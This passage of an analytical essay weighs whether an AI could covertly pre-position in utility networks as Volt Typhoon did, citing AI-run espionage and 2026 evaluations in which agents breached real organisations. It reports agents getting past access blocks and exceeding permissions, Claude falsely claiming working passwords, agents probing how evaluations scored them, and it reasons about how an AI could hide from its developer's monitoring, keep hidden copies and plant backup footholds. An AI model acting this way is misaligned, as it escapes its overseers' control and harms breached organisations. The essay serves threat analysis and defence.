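Chinese groups' use of AI shows what the technology can do inside real networks with a state's resources. In a 2025 interview, the FBI's Cynthia Kaiser said that Chinese government-backed hackers were trying AI at every stage of their attacks, and that it might make them "a little faster" (relayed in HS Today's *China is Using AI to Sharpen Every Link in Its Attack Chain*).

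That September, Anthropic detected a more ambitious operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the hackers chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had Claude do 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

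Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions. Claude also said it had working passwords when it didn't, and presented public information as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. An AI working alone would have to catch such mistakes itself, or it might enter a crisis relying on footholds that had never worked.

More recent operations have been larger. On 13 November 2026, the FBI warned that hackers were using ARTEX, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with software tools). In some intrusions, the hackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine.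 But The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* puts the number breached at about 140 in 11 days.

Another China-aligned group, Storm-0940, used ARTEX after compromising a backup service that many companies share. It tried to get into the Microsoft 365 accounts of more than 2,250 customers. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* stresses that this figure counts attempts, not breaches. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised customers, according to iAfrica. Even that lower number suggests that attackers who use AI and compromise a shared supplier can gain many footholds quickly.

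AI has also helped hackers after they break in. Infosecurity Magazine describes an intruder who used Anthropic's Claude Code to explore a victim's network, steal passwords and move between machines. The security company TrendAI attributes the intrusion, with low confidence, to Earth Lamia, a suspected Chinese group. In other intrusions, Chinese hackers have taken over AI agents that victims had already installed, which is a new form of living off the land.

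None of these operations was Volt Typhoon's, and most were very different in style. The FBI tells defenders to look for bursts of automated requests, which an operator typing a few commands a month wouldn't produce. Tom Kellerman of TrendAI thinks China's advantage lies less in AI than in how its groups share tools and access. These cases are good evidence that AI can do much of a state hacker's work, but they don't show that it could run a quiet campaign without the state.

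### Speed, copies and cheap labour

An AI would also have advantages that Volt Typhoon lacked. Volt Typhoon's operators did much of their work by hand, so each extra victim took more of their time. At $168 per break-in, an AI could get into fifty networks like Zero Energy for $8,400. Even if it had to repeat all fifty break-ins every month for five years, the total would be about $504,000. These figures leave out relays, failed attempts and research on each plant, and real networks might cost more or less to enter. But they suggest that labour would no longer be the main limit on how many networks an attacker could enter.

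An AI can also run many copies of itself at once, and when one copy learns something about a make of firewall, the others can use it within minutes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, a nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. No human hacking team could coordinate that many people so quickly.

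The same features can make an AI easier to catch. Copies of one model are likely to solve a problem in similar ways, so a defender who recognises the pattern in one network could look for it in others, whereas a careless human operator may expose only their own victims. The copies' messages also leave a record.

One of the main reasons to pre-position is that nobody can predict how long a break-in will take. That reason would be weaker for an AI that could reliably enter a utility in a day, because it could wait until shortly before it needed the access. It would then have to hide for days instead of years, so evidence about how long Volt Typhoon went undetected would matter much less. Early preparation would still have some value, because the AI would need to understand how each plant works and might face defenders who were already on alert.

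### Safety, money and patience

Volt Typhoon's operators work from a country that won't hand them over to the United States, so they could keep working even if the FBI cleaned their routers. After Anthropic detected that the hacking group GTG-1002 was using Claude, it banned the group's accounts over the next ten days as it found them. The hackers lost access to Claude, but they could look for another model. An AI's safety from shutdown depends on who controls the hardware it runs on. A developer that caught its own AI planting footholds could shut it down.

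Copies of the AI on other people's machines might survive, but it would have to hide them as well as its existing footholds. A friendly government could offer it a safer place to run, as several governments do in the AI Futures Project scenario. The AI would then have much the same protection as Volt Typhoon, as long as it stayed useful to that government.

Volt Typhoon also has a budget. An AI needs computing power for as long as it operates, and somebody has to pay for it. Some evidence suggests that theft could cover the cost. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon found hackers using stolen credentials for AI services to pay for AI agents, which then searched for more credentials. People set up that operation, but it shows that AI-run theft can fund more AI-run theft. However, the owners of the stolen accounts may notice the unexpected charges.

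Patience is harder to compare. An AI doesn't get bored or retire, but developers replace their models often. The best models of 2024 could barely do beginner-level hacking, so an AI that had started a five-year campaign then would now be badly outdated and might no longer be running. A state agency can keep the same goal while replacing its staff and equipment. An AI's campaign could last as long only if its developer kept the model running, a hidden copy survived, or its successors shared its goal.

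### Hiding from its own operators

Unlike a Volt Typhoon operator, an AI acting against its developers' wishes needs to hide its campaign from the people who run its computers. A relay network could hide the AI's location from a water company, but the company hosting the AI may be able to read what it did before its traffic reached the first relay.

This second observer is especially dangerous to a campaign because it can see every foothold at once. In the GTG-1002 operation, Claude kept files listing the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and how far each attack had progressed. If an AI kept similar notes on its developer's servers, one search could expose all its footholds. Even if the victims' networks were very different, the footholds would share a trace, as in the worst case of the secrecy model.

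But developers don't read everything. The GTG-1002 hackers split their attacks into tasks that each looked innocent and told Claude they were doing defensive testing. Anthropic caught them because the activity went on for so long. An AI that understood how its developer monitored it might avoid such sustained activity, though it would have to work more slowly.

The developer may also be unable to watch the model, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware. In 2025, these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones on cyber tasks, according to AISI. The gap is now 4 to 6 months, and Haigh expects open models to match Astra's hacking abilities during 2027. Whoever runs such a model could still watch it, but a hacker who wants it to break into utilities has no reason to stop it.

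### What the 2026 break-ins show about discovery

In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during evaluations by their developers or outside testers. The developers hadn't intended this, so the incidents provide some direct evidence of how quickly anyone notices an AI acting without permission.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the attack on Hugging Face. In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending on medicines. The agent got around repeated blocks on a Medicare statistics portal and reached files that weren't public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes breaches dating back to April. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached,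 warns AI minister* mentions one case at Google and one at Meta but gives no dates.

AISI's *Incident Report* says that during one of its cyber evaluations, agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. OpenAI writes that AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The others involved another developer's models.

| Incident | Entry | Discovery | Disclosure |
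|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's agents | 11–13 July 2026 | By 16 July; OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
| Australian Medicare portal, by an OpenAI agent | 18 June 2026 | August, by OpenAI | 10 September to the agency; later that month to the public |
| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July, by Anthropic |
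| Google's test incident | Undated in TechRadar | Undated in TechRadar | Undated in TechRadar |
| AISI's evaluation | Evaluation began 25 July 2026 | 28 July, by AISI | 3 August to OpenAI |

The attack on Hugging Face came to light within days, but it involved hundreds of agents, whereas only one agent breached the Medicare portal. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of its models' activity. This was at least six weeks after the agent got in. The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, and only from OpenAI's email. As at Littleton, the warning came from outside. It was also easy to miss, because OpenAI sent it to a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that often received hoaxes.

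The 84 days are how long the agency went without knowing about the breach. The agent may have used its access for only a small part of that time, so the figure isn't comparable to the nine months at Littleton. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent accessed public and non-public files, which doesn't require a lasting presence in the system.

No public account of these incidents shows an AI deliberately keeping access for its own later use. The Medicare case is the least clear, because Services Australia, which runs the portal, says the agent wrote files to an internal server. Investigators are still examining that claim, and the files could be leftovers from the agent's search. In Anthropic's tests, one model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems, but that isn't evidence that the model planned to return to them. METR thinks the agents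 in the Hugging Face incident mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation scored them, and they would have had little use for the access once the test was over.

The clearest case of an AI creating lasting access comes from the GTG-1002 campaign. Claude created a hidden user account at one victim, and Anthropic found evidence that the hackers passed long-term access to other teams. People wanted this access and presumably intended to use it. An AI can evidently do the technical work, but the incidents include no example of one choosing to do it for its own purposes.

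These incidents are also a poor sample. An AI that had successfully hidden a foothold wouldn't be in the table, and OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but the details of most of these cases aren't public. Many of the agents were trying to finish a task and may have made little effort to hide, though some made more. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's technology chief, said in an NCSC statement that some models had shown human-like deceptive behaviour and that relying on detection after an incident wouldn't be enough.

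### Defenders have AI too

Volt Typhoon mostly faced human defenders, many of them short of time, but a future AI intruder may face other AIs. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments that added AI defenders to simulated networks. Adding them lowered the AI attackers' success rates from between 41% and 100%, depending on the test, to between 0% and 55%. In one military scenario, the defender kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In a corporate one, it only slowed the attacker and cut the number of machines captured by 45%.

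Defenders can also use AI to fix the flaws that intruders exploit. Two British government pilot projects have helped find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. In a two-week search of a test version of its own research platform, AISI used AI models to find a configuration error that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. If a specialist institute had missed that error, a small utility probably has similar undiscovered ones.

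This objection is strongest against long waits. An intruder who enters a water company in 2026 and waits until 2031 has to stay hidden from the defensive tools of 2031. A better model could also search old logs again and recognise activity that everyone missed at the time. Volt Typhoon's oldest footholds began before defenders had such tools, so their five-year survival may overstate how long a new foothold would last.

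AI defence is weaker where nobody collects the evidence it needs. The experiments in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* found that monitoring was the critical variable, and that every successful move from one machine to another relied on credentials, much as Volt Typhoon's did. An AI defender can't compare a suspicious login with normal activity if the utility keeps no logs. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout makes a similar point in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, and warns that in operational technology (OT) a mistaken defensive action can be as disruptive as an attack. A water company might therefore reasonably refuse to let software disconnect its pump controls.

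AI defence may protect the largest utilities first and leave many small ones almost as exposed as before. That would still hinder a takeover plan that required compromising the largest electricity companies. It would do less to stop an intruder that could achieve its aim by disrupting many small utilities, at least until those utilities had cheap monitoring.

### Access that people give to an AI

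The other objection is that an AI might not need to break in. In the takeover ending of *AI 2027*, people give the AI its power, and existing proposals could also give AI agents considerable authority over important networks. ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'* describes a proposed British system in which agents would detect and contain breaches across government and critical sectors. The NCSC wants system owners to be able to authorise the agents to make significant changes in real time.

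An agent like that would have valid accounts, a reason to explore the network and permission to change it. Exploring and changing the network would be part of its normal work, so neither would look suspicious. Volt Typhoon had to steal its access, so more relevant evidence would show whether developers can identify a model's goals before giving it such a job, and whether owners can limit what it does afterwards.

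The NCSC's plan has not yet been carried out, and it would keep the agents under their owners' control. Owners would also know which systems each agent could reach, and could withdraw its access as soon as they became suspicious. An AI that expected this might plant hidden footholds as a backup, which would take far less effort from inside than Volt Typhoon needed. As in *AI 2027*, though, the risk of being caught would be a good reason not to plant any, unless the AI expected to lose its official access soon anyway.
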